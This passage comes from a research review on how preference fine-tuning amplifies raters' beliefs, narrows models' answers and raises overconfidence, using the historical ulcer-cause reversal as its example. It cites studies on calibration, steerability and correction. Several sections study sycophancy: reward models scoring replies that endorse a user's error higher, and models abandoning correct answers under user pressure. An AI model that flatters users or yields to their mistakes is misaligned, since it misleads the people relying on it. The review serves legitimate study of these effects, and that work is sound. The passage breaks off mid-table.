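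Shapira and colleagues also conclude that a base model confident in its own knowledge "effectively eliminates" the amplification. That is true under weak pressure, but Z also depends on p and is small when the base model seldom gives the answer that raters prefer. With a reward gap of ln 3, a view that the base model gives 1 per cent of the time would reach 21 per cent at β = 3 and 99.8 per cent at β = 10. Confidence therefore protects a base model well against raters who mildly share its view, but much less against raters who oppose it. This matters for correcting mistakes, since ratings from gastroenterologists who had accepted the bacterial account by 1995 could have moved a model a long way from the acid account.

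When pressure is weak, the direction of change depends on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of replies with the feature minus the average score of replies without it. Shapira and colleagues showed that, if the Bradley–Terry formula is correctly specified, this gap equals the raters' average log-odds of preferring the reply with the feature, taken over all pairs of one reply with it and one without. A few heavy losses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten acid replies beat the bacterial replies 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth recommends something reckless and wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters choose acid in 54 per cent of these pairs, yet the mean gap is −0.09.

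Stronger pressure can reverse the direction of the change. In the same example, training at a β close to zero would make acid replies very slightly rarer. Training at β = 1 would raise them from 60 to 67 per cent, because the reckless replies that lowered their average rating would have almost disappeared. Under strong pressure, the best-liked replies of each kind matter more than the average ones. A rare but excellent reply about bacteria could likewise overtake the acid replies if raters recognised its quality.

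For preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, Shapira and colleagues proved a weaker result, that the learned gap still follows the raters' lean if the lean is large enough compared with the error in the reward model's predictions. Otherwise the gap can have the opposite sign, and they construct a set of preferences among four replies for which it does.

### Reward models that favoured the user's mistake

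Shapira and colleagues also measured how often such gaps occur in existing reward models. They used versions of questions from factual benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, in which a user hesitantly suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate and correct any mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion weights, scored the replies.

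On most prompts, replies that corrected the user's error scored higher on average than replies that supported it, but on roughly 30 to 40 per cent the supporting replies scored higher. That share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer, and it was similar for all three reward models.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. Like Sharma and colleagues, they kept the highest-scoring of N replies, in this case from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, the model agreed with users more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A version of the model that had also been through reinforcement learning agreed with users more than the original did.

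This method, called best-of-N selection, has a strong effect even when N is small. In the two-answer example, the model gives the dissenting answer only if all N drafts contain it, so with N = 4 the consensus share is 97.4 per cent. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a reward model that reliably scored the consensus answer slightly higher would produce the same result as one that scored it far higher.

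The second test is partly a consistency check, since replies that score higher on average will usually also fill the top places, but it measured the gap on replies from a different model, which makes the result less circular. The researchers acknowledge a more serious problem with the first test. The two sets of replies were generated with different instructions, and the supportive ones may have sounded warmer or more assured. The researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect style. A few prompts also had no factual answer, such as one in which the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

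### From the user's belief to the grader's

The experiment concerned agreement with users, but Shapira and colleagues stated their first theorem for any feature of a reply, so it applies unchanged if the feature is naming acid as the cause of ulcers. Their result about raters' log-odds compares replies that agree with a user and replies that correct one, but the proof needs only two groups of replies. Applying this mathematics to graders' beliefs is an inference they did not draw.

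A shared belief among graders would be a bias towards one side of a debate, whereas Shapira and colleagues say explicitly that the bias they study is not. On a neutral question, the graders' belief would affect the model's answer with no user's opinion to offset it.

The theorems describe what follows once a reward gap exists. They cannot show that graders' beliefs produce such a gap, and the figure of 30 to 40 per cent is not an estimate of how often they do. To find out whether and how often this happens, researchers would need reward models trained on ratings from people whose beliefs had been recorded.

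### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

Fine-tuning can make a model nearly certain of an answer even when the reward model is perfect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses training with an oracle reward model, which represents the raters' preferences perfectly. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers and there is no distance penalty, the trained model gives that answer every time, because sometimes giving the lower-scoring answer would reduce its average reward, however small the difference in scores. The paper calls the extreme outcome, in which the model practically ignores minority preferences, preference collapse.

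The penalty softens this but introduces other distortions. With two answers, the trained model reproduces the raters' shares if β is 1 and the base model gives both answers equal probability. Raising β exaggerates the majority's preference. Xiao and colleagues found that at β = 10, an answer preferred by more than 70 per cent of raters gets a share above 99 per cent in the model's output.

An unbalanced base model distorts the result differently, because its original lean carries over into the trained model. If it gives acid as the cause of ulcers 99 per cent of the time and three-quarters of raters correctly prefer bacteria, training at β = 1 is too weak to overcome that lean and lifts the bacterial answer to only 3 per cent.

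To see whether such imbalance occurs in practice, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of replies from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the replies' probabilities before reinforcement learning. One reply was often far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences between them were more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of the imbalance, because a long text is almost always less probable than a short one. An imbalance between two particular texts is weak evidence of whether a model neglects a view, because the model could express that view in thousands of ways.

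Xiao and colleagues want the model to match raters' shares only on questions that have no single correct answer. On a settled question, amplification is useful. If three-quarters of raters recognise the correct dose of a drug, a model that gives that dose nearly every time serves patients better than one that gives a wrong dose a quarter of the time. The acid theory looked settled to gastroenterologists in 1985, so a developer who relied on them to decide which questions were settled would have amplified the wrong answer. Matching their shares would have preserved more dissent, but the shares would still have measured opinion among gastroenterologists, not the probability that acid was the cause.

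### What real training adds to the arithmetic

The exact solution is an idealisation because Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, whereas real training uses finite data and usually stops before it reaches the optimum. Stopping early reduces the distortion, as Xiao and colleagues note, but the model is still moving towards the same target, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. Training very hard against an imperfect reward can also make answers worse, according to earlier work that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, and direct methods such as DPO have a similar problem. A developer who noticed this would probably optimise less aggressively. How far preference fine-tuning has narrowed the answers of actual models has to be measured.

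The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. A reward model that has fitted its training comparisons too closely may give the consensus answer an advantage of 3.3 where the raters' choices justify 1.1. Training at β = 1 would then have the same effect as training at β = 3 with accurate scores. Xiao and colleagues suggest that in such cases developers' choice of penalty may partly correct the exaggerated scores, which would make the distortion fairly minor. Settings between 10 and 100 therefore do not prove that real models have reached the right-hand columns of the tables.

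Raters also disagree with one another, and Slocum and colleagues put the rate of disagreement at 37 per cent in the Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. If every pair of replies were equally divisive, each rater would have picked the more popular reply about 75 per cent of the time, the same lean as in the invented example. Much of the disagreement is thought to be random error, which amplification would filter out as a majority vote does. If equal numbers of raters held opposite beliefs, the reward gap would be zero. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that distortions shared by raters plausibly reach the model's behaviour if training preserves them.

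A preference dataset covers so many subjects that it may contain only a few comparisons on any one dispute, or none. With none, the reward model has to extrapolate from other questions, for instance from raters' general preference for textbook answers. With only a few, the choices can be lopsided by chance. Even if raters have no lean on a question, eight comparisons will split 6 to 2 or more unevenly about 29 per cent of the time. A reward model that fitted such a split exactly would learn a reward gap of at least ln 3, and half of these accidental gaps would favour dissent. Reward models learn from many questions at once, which should smooth out most of these accidents, but not a preference for the textbook view that raters showed across many questions.

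## What post-training does to a pretrained model's uncertainty

According to the formulas, a base model that blames acid for ulcers in 60 answers out of 100 will blame it in nearly all of them after strong enough preference fine-tuning. Several groups have compared real base models with their tuned versions, and most found the tuned models more certain. But they used "uncertainty" to mean different quantities, and one can change without the others changing.

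### What a 60/40 split means

Pretraining only rewards a model for predicting text. When a base model answers "acid" 60 times in 100 and "bacteria" 40 times, the split may therefore reflect only how often authors printed each view, not how likely each is to be true. If 600 passages in the training data name acid as the cause and 400 name bacteria, 60/40 is the best forecast of which cause another passage will name. If a publisher then reissues an old textbook and adds 500 passages that name acid, the best forecast moves to 73/27, although nobody has run a new experiment.

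A model's credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to the claim being true. This can differ from the spread of views it reproduces from its training text. The training text of a model pretrained in 1996 would have included decades of textbooks that blamed ulcers on acid and a few years of reports on antibiotic trials. The model might name acid as the cause in most sentences it completed about ulcers, yet put 90 per cent on bacteria if asked which theory the trials favoured. Researchers can't observe credence directly, so they estimate it by asking the model whether an answer is true and reading off the probability of "true", or by asking it for a percentage.

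Hedged wording is separate from the spread of a model's answers. If a model always replied that acid is probably the main cause but some researchers suspect a bacterium, its answers would have no spread, yet every reader would learn that the question was open. If it instead gave 60 firm replies about acid and 40 about bacteria, its answers would have a wide spread, but a reader who saw only one of them would not learn of the dispute. Losing the spread therefore does no harm if the remaining answer is the hedged one.

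Researchers can also measure calibration when the right answers are known. When a well-calibrated model is 80 per cent confident, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into ten bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. A perfect score is 0, and a model that is always 95 per cent confident but right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.35. Researchers cannot calculate this error in a contested field because they have no answer key.

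### Near-certain errors on trivia

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest rise in confident mistakes. The study compared five base models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families with their tuned versions on 22,267 trivia questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a model's most probable answer, and counted 95 per cent or more as high.

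| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Wrong among confident answers, base | Wrong among confident answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

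The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, give context for the 10- to 35-fold increase in confident errors. Confident right answers also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common, so part of the increase in errors comes from a general rise in confidence. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from less than 4 per cent in the base models to between one in ten and one in four after post-training.

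After tuning, asking a model the same question several times also became less useful for spotting errors. Variation among the answers can warn a user that they may be wrong. Huang and colleagues scored how well this variation separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned models. When the researchers drew ten new answers to the questions that tuned models had got confidently wrong, 68 per cent of the errors came back unchanged.

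The paper's tables are inconsistent in places. After tuning, accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points in the headline comparison but rises by 9 to 15 points in a breakdown by question set. In that breakdown, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 92 to 924, which is tenfold rather than 35-fold. Every version shows at least a tenfold rise, so the increase is fairly certain, but the upper end of the range is not.

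A program marked the answers by searching for the expected name or a listed alias, so it could count a correct answer in unusual words as an error. Two annotators read 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong, so mismarking can explain very little of the rise.

The format of the question also explains some of the increase in confident errors. A tuned model normally receives questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. When Huang and colleagues gave tuned models plain text instead, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama-3-8B. These counts were still 4 to 14 times those of the base models, and the researchers concluded that the changed weights account for most of the problem. By simple count, though, removing the chat format eliminated most of the increase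 for Qwen and Llama. Post-training also teaches a model how to respond to that format, so it is probably responsible for both parts of the increase.

The models had between 7 billion and 15 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the confident errors clustered on questions about little-known people and places. A base model spreads its probability over many names on such questions because its training text contains almost nothing about them. Training text from 1985 would have contained a great deal about the cause of ulcers, most of it in agreement. The formula for the trained model is the same in both situations, but Huang and colleagues tested only uncertainty that comes from missing text.

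The models' errors did show up in their internal activity. The researchers trained simple classifiers on this activity in Mistral-7B to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Near the final layer, the classifiers scored 0.81 for the base model and 0.80 for a tuned copy after ten further rounds of DPO. Preference fine-tuning had evidently not erased the signal the classifiers used, although that signal may have reflected how familiar a name was rather than the model's degree of belief.

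### One model at four stages

Most developers publish only the first and last versions of a model, so it is impossible to tell which part of post-training raised its confidence. The Tülu 3 project released the intermediate versions of a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, and Huang and colleagues tested each on the same questions. The table gives the number of confident errors, the share of confident answers that were wrong, and the entropy of the first token (a measure of how widely probability is spread), expressed as the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

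| Stage | Confident errors | Wrong among confident answers | Equivalent number of first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.1% | 38 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.1% | 17 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 9 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 852 | 13.5% | 7 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no comparisons between answers, quadrupled confident errors. DPO, a form of preference fine-tuning, added the largest number, 363 of the 789 extra errors, but more than half came from other stages of training.

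The final stage used rewards from programs that mark an answer right or wrong, and confident errors still rose by 37 per cent. A model can evidently become overconfident about trivia even when no rater has an opinion about it. In contested fields, the narrowing of a model's answers is therefore separate from the effect of raters' beliefs. Several kinds of post-training cause narrowing, and raters' beliefs matter only if they influence which answer remains.

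A similar sequence for a Mistral model shows how fragile the measure is. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then jumped to 655 after DPO. The fall came from longer answers. The base model answered in about three tokens, while the supervised fine-tuned model used sentences of ten or more, whose filler words pulled the average probability below the 95 per cent threshold. At a threshold of 80 per cent, the supervised fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

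### A ceiling on the reward gap

Huang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way DPO learns from a comparison. A model can always lower its training loss by widening the gap between the winning answer and the losing one, however wide the gap already is. Their bounded-margin method stops this at a ceiling M:

loss = −ln σ(min(g, M)), with M = 3.8 × e^(−H / ln V)

Here g is the reward gap that the trained model's probabilities imply, H is the entropy of the starting model's answer, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once g reaches M, the comparison no longer affects the weights. If the starting model is certain, M is 3.8, which corresponds to raters choosing the winning answer 98 per cent of the time. If the starting model spreads its probability evenly over every token, M falls to 1.4, which corresponds to 80 per cent. A model can therefore gain less confidence where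 it began uncertain.

The method was tested on a Mistral-7B model that had already been post-trained, with up to ten passes over the same preference data.

| Passes over the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Calibration error, standard DPO | Calibration error, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 |
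| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The paper's headline cut of 35 per cent comes from the eighth pass. After one pass, the cut was 2.4 per cent. Over the ten passes, standard DPO also lost nearly 5 points of accuracy, while the version with the ceiling lost none. The ceiling mainly kept a tuned model from getting much worse. It did not restore the base model's caution, since about 1,500 confident errors remained, compared with 63 for the base model, and calibration error kept rising even with the ceiling.

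The ceiling is probably too high for contested questions. If many comparisons about ulcers had split 75 to 25 in favour of acid, DPO's target reward gap would be 1.1, which is below even the ceiling's lowest value. The method would not change that lean, and strong optimisation pressure could still turn it into near certainty. The method would help more on subjects with only one or two comparisons, all favouring the same side, because standard DPO can then widen the gap without limit.

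### A study that found the opposite

In some comparisons, post-training improves calibration. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, evaluated 80 models and found that the post-trained versions of Qwen3 were better calibrated than the base versions. This held across model sizes and for three measures of confidence: token probabilities, a number the model gave when asked, and another model's assessment of the hedging words in its reply. Tuned models were also better at giving their wrong answers lower confidence than their right ones.

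A year later, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six base models and their tuned versions, including two sizes of Qwen3, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They found the reverse in every pair. The tuned versions in the table received their questions in the chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
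|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but less well calibrated. In each family, calibration worsened at most about half as much in the bigger model as in the smaller one. This is some reason to think that results from small models overstate the problem for large ones, though tuning nearly doubled the calibration error of even the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

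The two studies gave the models different tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model answer immediately and read the probabilities of the four option letters. Tao and colleagues used a harder exam and asked for brief reasoning, then an answer and an uncertainty score in a fixed format. Their token measure averaged over the whole reply, including the reasoning, so it reflects how predictable the model's wording was as well as its confidence in the answer. They also discarded replies that broke the format. Base models have not been trained to follow such instructions, so the setup may have put them at a disadvantage largely unrelated to uncertainty.

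Reasoning may itself improve calibration. In the 2025 study, the version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering was better calibrated than the ordinary tuned version, often without being more accurate. This setup is closer to how people now use models, since many current ones reason before they answer. A tuned model seems to be overconfident when it answers immediately, but the confidence it reports after working through a question can be more trustworthy. Hedging words were the best calibrated of the three measures, which is encouraging for contested questions because readers see the words and not the probabilities.

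Asking a tuned model for its confidence does not always help, however. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage without reasoning, tuned models were again worse calibrated than base models in all six pairs. They also found what they call an ownership bias, in which the models gave an answer 16 to 27 points more confidence, depending on the measure, when the conversation presented it as their own rather than the user's. Moving the answer to the user's side of the conversation narrowed the calibration gap between base and tuned models without retraining.

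*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers one reason why developers let this happen. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that admits ignorance. Developers who tune for benchmark scores will therefore tend to select models that guess confidently, whatever the raters preferred.

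### When extra confidence helps

Greater certainty is useful if the model was already right. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) studied 56 models with 0.3 billion to 32 billion weights. They offered each model a true answer and a plausible false one, and measured its truth margin, the logarithm of the odds it gave the true answer over the false one. Then they added a message in favour of the false answer, such as an expert's opinion or a user's very confident claim, and checked whether the model switched.

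On identical questions, tuned models switched under pressure 16.3 per cent of the time and base models 23.3 per cent. The improvement came almost entirely from a larger truth margin. Relative to the spread of its own margins, a tuned model moved about as far under pressure as a base model, but it started further from the point of switching. Tuned models with more than 7 billion weights were reliably more robust than their base versions. Below that size the results were mixed, and some tuned models did much worse than their base versions.

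De Marez and colleagues kept only questions on which the model already favoured the truth, which left 87 distinct questions in the paired comparison. They therefore measured how tuning strengthens correct answers but not how it affects wrong ones, which the trivia results suggest it often strengthens too. A model pretrained on the medicine of 1985 would have favoured acid as the cause of ulcers. A larger margin for that answer would have made it harder for a user citing the Lancet study to correct the model, just as a larger margin for a true answer makes the model harder to mislead. De Marez and colleagues also noted a possible drawback of fixing overconfidence: training that shrinks a model's margins could make it easier to talk out of correct answers.

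Post-training can also replace a wrong answer with a right one. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common myths, in 2022, the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. This makes sense because pretraining rewards imitation, and larger models are better at imitating human writing, including its myths. Bai and colleagues raised accuracy on the benchmark by training on crowdworkers' ratings, which therefore corrected something that pretraining had got wrong. This is the best evidence against treating the base model as a neutral record that post-training spoils, although it concerns only myths that experts reject.

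### Questions without a right answer

Surveys and psychology experiments have no answer key in the usual sense, so researchers compare a model's answers with the range of answers people give. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's responses. Base models did better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

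The average differences were small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. The widest gaps were in tests of language and reasoning. In reasoning tasks, some of the lost similarity to people is an improvement, because people make mistakes that developers want to train out.

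Binz and colleagues also checked whether tuning had merely made the models more predictable. If tuning only exaggerated each model's favourite answer, that favourite should have matched people's responses as often as before. It did not, so tuning must have changed the favourite in some cases. Amplification can produce this change if raters' preference is strong enough to overturn the base model's favourite, but Binz and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

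Fine-tuning can also widen the spread of answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured spread by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. That chance is 52 per cent (0.6² + 0.4²) for a 60/40 split and 95 per cent for a 97.6/2.4 split. They divided the model's chance of a match by people's, so a ratio of 1 means the same spread and a ratio above 1 means the model's is narrower.

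Before further training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on large social surveys. Supervised fine-tuning on people's survey answers brought all four close to 1, the human level. On programming tasks, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both directions. All four had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment shows that an earlier narrowing can be reversed, at least on the questions that the new data cover.

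The method worked because the training data contained the disagreement in its true proportions, which preference fine-tuning usually distorts. Skobelev and colleagues cite work in which annotators tended to favour replies that were already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives were equally correct. That would push ratings towards conventional answers whether or not any rater had a view on the subject. The paper also cites mixed evidence on the size of the effect. In one experiment, reinforcement learning from human feedback narrowed the range of summaries a model wrote but made no meaningful difference to its replies to instructions.

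### The order of the training stages

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data so they could compare it directly with the mixture in the trained models' answers. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built eleven training sets, in which the share of examples representing one group ranged from none to all. They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion weights on these sets, always beginning with supervised fine-tuning. Some models received no further training, while others went on to DPO, to a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or to both in either order.

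On questions that the training data covered in different wording, the models leaned further than the data did. Llama-3.1-8B's lean on the party questions was on average 12 percentage points greater than the imbalance in the training data. Training paths that ended with supervised fine-tuning or DPO exaggerated the imbalance most, and paths that ended with GRPO exaggerated it least, especially if DPO came before GRPO.

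Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how GRPO works. It samples several answers from the model and rewards each relative to the others. If DPO has already made the model so confident that it gives the same answer nearly every time, the rewards hardly differ, and the model has little to learn from. DPO left the models highly confident across the different mixtures of opinion. A model trained this way could therefore split its answers evenly between the parties over the whole questionnaire and still be nearly certain on each question.

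Two results limit what this implies for contested fields. On questions the training data did not cover, the models leaned in the same direction as the data but usually less strongly, so the exaggeration mostly did not generalise. Reasoning before answering also largely removed the exaggeration. The models still learned the opinions, but their lean stayed close to the mixture in the data.

The experiment did not measure the base models' opinions, because none of the three had learned to answer in the required format, and each chose the first option on the list at least 95 per cent of the time. Similarly, on a contested scientific question, a base model might look firmly decided or evenly split only because of how the researcher laid out the options. Any test of whether base models are undecided would have to put the question in several forms, including ordinary prose for the model to continue.

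### Scientific disputes and reversed consensus

None of these comparisons of base and tuned models used an open scientific dispute. The nearest evidence comes from tests of tuned models alone, and it is mixed. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Hinks (2026) asked models to judge biological hypotheses using real findings from drug, gene-editing and human genetic studies. Both open and frontier models were systematically underconfident, and their forecasts scored about as well as always predicting the average rate. Overconfidence on trivia therefore need not carry over to judging evidence.

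*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested models on sets of constraints that no answer could satisfy completely. One answer satisfied more of the constraints, while another satisfied fewer but fitted what biologists would expect. Given the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the better-supported answer 90 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 96 per cent of the time. Given the same constraints rewritten as reports from different laboratories, Claude Opus 5 often chose the expected biology instead, while GPT-5.6 Sol's choices changed less.

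That looks much like a physician in 1985 reading the Perth study, but the experiment has no base models, so the preference for expected biology could come from pretraining text as easily as from raters. The preference may also be sensible, because a reader of real laboratory reports has good reason to suspect that a surprising result comes from a difference in method, and the models could not check this from the invented reports.

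Questions on which the consensus has since reversed would make a better test, because the answer is now known. One search found no test that compares base and tuned models on such questions. The closest result was an example in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), in which a small tuned model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, confidently repeated a claim that later work had overturned. This is a single example without the base model's answer, so it cannot show whether tuning made the model more confident in the claim or left its confidence unchanged.

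The ulcer question would no longer work as a test, because the training data of any model pretrained today covers the bacterium and probably the Nobel Prize as well. Researchers would need a base model pretrained only on text from before the reversal, and raters whose beliefs matched those of the time. That would be hard to arrange for 1985 but easier for a reversal within the past few years. With a dispute that is still open, researchers would need neither. They could put the same question to a model at each stage of its training and record the share of answers on each side, the probability it gives each claim when asked directly, and how often it hedges. They could not tell whether the final model was right, since the correct answer would be unknown, but they could see whether one side had come to dominate its answers, and at which stage.

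## When a field's mistake becomes harder to dislodge

The argument's fifth premise is that a model's mistake will be hard to correct because it has become entrenched. Entrenchment can mean that a view becomes more probable in the model's answers, that the model keeps giving it when a user supplies good evidence against it, or that it passes into the text and ratings that train later models. A model that gives the wrong answer nearly every time may still be easy to correct. It might name acid as the cause of ulcers 98 times in 100 but switch to bacteria as soon as a user pasted in the Lancet study, while another model might hedge every answer and ignore the study.

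### The cost of extra certainty

Post-training often makes models more certain, at least when they answer without reasoning first. The harm this does depends on how often the majority view is right. Suppose it is right on 80 per cent of disputed questions, and three models always side with it, with stated confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.98. All three would get the same score on a test that only counts right answers.

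Two standard scores take a model's stated confidence into account. The Brier score is the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the view is true and 0 if it is false. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. Lower is better on both. The table adds a fourth model that is almost certain.

| Stated confidence | Brier score when right | Brier score when wrong | Average Brier score | Log loss when right | Log loss when wrong | Average log loss |
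|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.200 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.192 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.80 |
| 0.9999 | under 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.200 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.84 |

Both averages are best at 0.8, the true rate, which is why developers can also use such scores as a training signal. The model at 0.98 beats the underconfident model on the Brier score but does much worse on log loss. The Brier score for a single wrong answer is at most 1, so raising the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.9999 adds only 0.008 to the average. Log loss has no upper limit, and the same change more than doubles the average log loss.

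Log loss is the better guide to entrenchment because it reflects how much evidence a reader would need to recover from the mistake. Suppose a trial's result is 20 times as likely if bacteria cause ulcers as if acid does. A reader who gave acid a probability of 80 per cent before the trial should lower it to 17 per cent afterwards. A reader who started at 98 per cent should lower it only to 71 per cent, and one who started at 99.99 per cent should barely change it.

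The result depends on the assumed 80 per cent. If the majority were right on more than about 92 per cent of disputed questions, a confidence of 0.98 would beat 0.8 on log loss too. Nobody knows how often the majority is right on the questions now in dispute.

### Asking a tuned model for the other side

A firm default does less harm if users can still get the alternative by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training a model towards one side weakens its ability to give the other side on request, which they call steerability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested each copy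 on 1,536 questions it had not seen, including every question about work and family.

At each stage the researchers recorded which side the model took by default. They also told it to answer according to each side in turn, and asked it which of the two answers expressed a given side. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 as percentages, averaged over the twelve training runs. The last column shows the results after the finished models were trained again, only on matching answers to sides.

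| Measure | Base model | After one-sided supervised fine-tuning | After extra training on matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognises which answer fits either side | 76 | 11 | 94 |

The drop to 0.9 per cent overstates the loss because it comes from a forced choice between two options. When the models were told to argue for the untrained side in their own words, another model rated how well they complied, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is complete. The rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still above neutral, so the models could usually still argue for the side they could no longer pick.

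Preference fine-tuning had similar effects. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80 per cent at a β of 0.5 and fell below 25 per cent at a β of 20. For reinforcement learning, the researchers also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing a quarter of the preferences. The resulting reward models still scored the majority's side higher on at least 83 per cent of unseen questions for every value. At the strongest pressure, the language model took that side by default 93 per cent of the time, about as often as when the raters were unanimous. With a 55/45 split, it did so 70 per cent of the time. These results directly support the argument's third and fourth premises, although the raters were simulated and the rewards concerned values.

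The reward gaps were also much smaller than the Bradley–Terry formula would give. For a 75/25 split the formula gives 1.1, but the median gaps were 0.26 or less, probably because the reward models trained only briefly. Optimisation at a β of 20 or less mostly left the default on the side the base model already favoured.

The result was weaker on survey questions. Training towards one political group's answers reduced steerability from 46 to 31 per cent, but the base model was already poor at the task. Dierking and colleagues also cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base versions across a broad set of tasks. Real post-training mixes many objectives and rarely pushes a single view this hard, so the near-total loss is best read as an extreme case.

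Asking a model to adopt a perspective is also different from giving it evidence. In 1985 a physician might have asked a model to answer as someone who accepted Marshall's hypothesis would. A model that complied might still not have changed its own answer when given his data.

### New evidence against a familiar claim

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models when the prompt contradicted a fact the models had learned. In one condition, a single sentence said that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In the other, a short passage also described his professional basketball career. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in per cent.

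| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

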